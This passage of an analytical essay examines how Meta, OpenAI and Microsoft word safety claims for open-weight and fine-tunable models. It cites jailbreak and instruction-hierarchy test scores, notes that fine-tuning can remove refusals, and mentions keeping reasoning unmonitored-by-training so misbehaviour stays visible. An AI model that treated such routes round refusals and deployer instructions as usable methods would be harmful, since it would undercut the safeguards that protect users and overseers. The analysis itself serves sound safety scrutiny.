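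The card marks the cyber and loss-of-control ratings as inferred. Muse Spark 1.0 was rated moderate or lower in both areas, and Glimmer is broadly weaker, so Meta concludes that Glimmer is also moderate or lower.

The inference would hold if Muse Spark's rating had depended only on what the model could do. In cybersecurity, it depended mostly on that. Meta cited a substantial gap between the model's skills and those an attacker would need, and Muse Spark solved 65.4% of one set of hacking challenges, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Meta also cited the model's refusals, and described its own monitoring of misuse as "an additional compensating control". Meta does not monitor a copy of Glimmer on a home computer, and the person running it can remove the refusals. The rating may still be right, since the gap in skill was large, but it needs to be justified by skill alone.

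Meta tested Glimmer directly in chemistry and biology, where the inference wouldn't have worked anyway because Muse Spark had been high risk before safeguards. Glimmer scored lower than Muse Spark on all six tests in the table above, and Gemma 4, a Google model of almost the same size, beat it on four. Both facts support the lower rating, but the scores are for the model as Meta made it and don't show what specialist training would add. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that LoRA fine-tuning of the model fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, so outsiders can train it far more easily than Muse Spark Open.

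In the card, Meta recommends deploying Glimmer "not as an endpoint in itself" but as part of a system with further guardrails, and it evaluated Glimmer in systems that filtered both prompts and responses. A business that runs the model without such filters would therefore be running a less protected system than the ones Meta tested.

### Claims about fine-tuned copies on a provider's servers

Companies that sell fine-tuning describe their safeguards differently because each customer gets a new model. OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks on customers' copies, so their safeguard claims cover altered versions, which Meta's wording on Muse Spark Open does not address. But these claims describe a procedure and give no result that a reader could check.

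The table puts the main claims side by side. Quotation marks show the developer's own words.

| Date | Model or service | Claim | Kind | Evidence, and whether it covers altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Microsoft, fine-tuning on Azure | Screens training data and tests each tuned model | Safeguard | Describes a check on customers' copies, with no success rate |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, both sizes (OpenAI) | "designed to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default" | Propensity | Refusal and jailbreak tests of the released models only |
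| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | "did not reach High capability" | Inability | Worst-case test, which covers altered versions in biology and cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | "moderate or lower" chemical and biological risk | Safeguard | Tests of a closed model, with refusals measured on Meta's own service |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | Moderate or lower after safeguards, now including cyber | Safeguard | The rating assumes that Meta's safeguards are in place |
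| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer (Meta) | "Moderate or lower risk (inferred)" for cyber | Inability | Comparison with Muse Spark, without a retrained copy |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" | Safeguard | The announcement gives no result for a retrained copy |
| Undated | OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning | Tests each tuned model in 13 categories | Safeguard | Describes a check on customers' copies, with unpublished pass marks |

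### One result written three ways

Claims about the same result can mean different things depending on their wording. In OpenAI's standard test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000 on requests for help with non-violent crime, meaning the graders judged none of its replies unsafe. The following sentences are invented examples of claims someone could base on that score.

It would be an overclaim to say "gpt-oss-120b cannot help anyone commit a non-violent crime." The test recorded the model's behaviour, which doesn't establish inability. The model might have been able to explain how to commit fraud but refused. "Anyone" also includes people who retrain the model, whom the test didn't cover.

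An accurate propensity claim would be: "In OpenAI's standard test, automated graders judged none of gpt-oss-120b's replies to requests about non-violent crime to be unsafe." But this leaves out how demanding the test was. The other three models in the comparison scored 0.983, 0.991 and 0.983 in this category, which would fit a set of about 116 requests with one or two failures per model. If that guess is right, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.5%. OpenAI's other tests matter more because they found failures that the standard test did not. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to requests of this kind, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.979. In the harder test with longer conversations, it scored 0.692, the best result of the four models, which means about 31% of its replies were judged unsafe.

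A claim that someone could safely rely on needs more room:

> "These results are for gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI published it in August 2025. It gave no unsafe replies about non-violent crime in our standard test, but about 31% of its replies on this subject were unsafe in a harder test with longer conversations. Anyone can download and retrain the model, and we cannot withdraw it. When we trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests, it refused almost none of them, so these figures do not predict how an altered copy will behave."

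This version includes the model, both tests, the route of release and what happens after fine-tuning. Everything in it comes from OpenAI's own publications, so the only drawbacks for the company would have been some extra space and a less impressive headline figure.

The last two sentences would have to change for a model that customers can only fine-tune through an API, and might read: "Customers can train copies with different weights. We test each copy on 200 requests in this category and block any that gives more than four unsafe replies. When a red team submitted 50 harmful datasets, three of the resulting models passed." The numbers are made up, but a provider could measure all of them. A reader would then know how strict the check is and how often it fails.

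### The developers' replies

Developers have reasonable answers to the complaint that they rely too heavily on refusal. One is that most people encounter a model's default behaviour. Several companies host Muse Spark Open for customers who will never handle the weights, and one unaltered Qwen model had nearly as many downloads in 2025 as the thousands of uncensored models on Sokhansanj's list combined. A model that refuses by default also protects a teenager who asks it about self-harm, or a business that doesn't want its customer-service bot to write hate speech. Refusal rates are the right evidence for those purposes.

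This reply supports propensity claims, as long as the developer words them that way. It covers fewer people than it seems to, because benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, and a business that adapts the model to its own work ends up with a version the developer never tested. Even unaltered models can produce text that the default promise doesn't cover. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning that gpt-oss writes before its answers, so that others could monitor it for misbehaviour. It warns that this reasoning may contain language that breaks its safety policies, so developers who build on the model have to filter the reasoning before showing it to users.

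Another reply is that whoever deploys a model shares responsibility for it. OpenAI tells businesses that they may need to add safeguards to match those in its own products. Meta recommends extra guardrails for Glimmer. NVIDIA, which hosts Glimmer, goes further and states that "Users are responsible for model inputs and outputs." It also advises testing each application separately, because no developer can foresee every use. This division of labour is sensible when the deployer is honest, since a hospital, for example, knows its patients and rules better than Meta does.

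The division works only if the deployer has effective tools, and OpenAI acknowledges a weakness in one of them. It trained gpt-oss to give the deployer's standing instructions priority over what a user types. In one test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" when the instructions forbade it. gpt-oss-120b resisted 78.0% of the time and the smaller model 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that a developer may be less able to stop jailbreaks with standing instructions than OpenAI is with its own model. As OpenAI points out, developers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but the same freedom lets others fine-tune the refusals away.

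Asking deployers to share responsibility for safety addresses careless use but not deliberate misuse. When the deployer is the person who wants the model to be harmful, they will not add guardrails. For open-weight models, the developer's last decision that can affect such misuse is whether to publish the weights.

Meta also defends openness by saying that releasing weights is "part of how safety work advances across the field". The research on refusals supports this, since most of it used Llama models. But a reason to publish a model doesn't make claims about that model more accurate. Meta also limits what it releases. According to TechCentral.ie, which cites Bloomberg, Alexandr Wang of Meta said that the company generally doesn't release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons, and it has kept a newer model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta therefore seems to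 accept that how a model is released changes the risk, but its wording for Muse Spark Open leaves this out.
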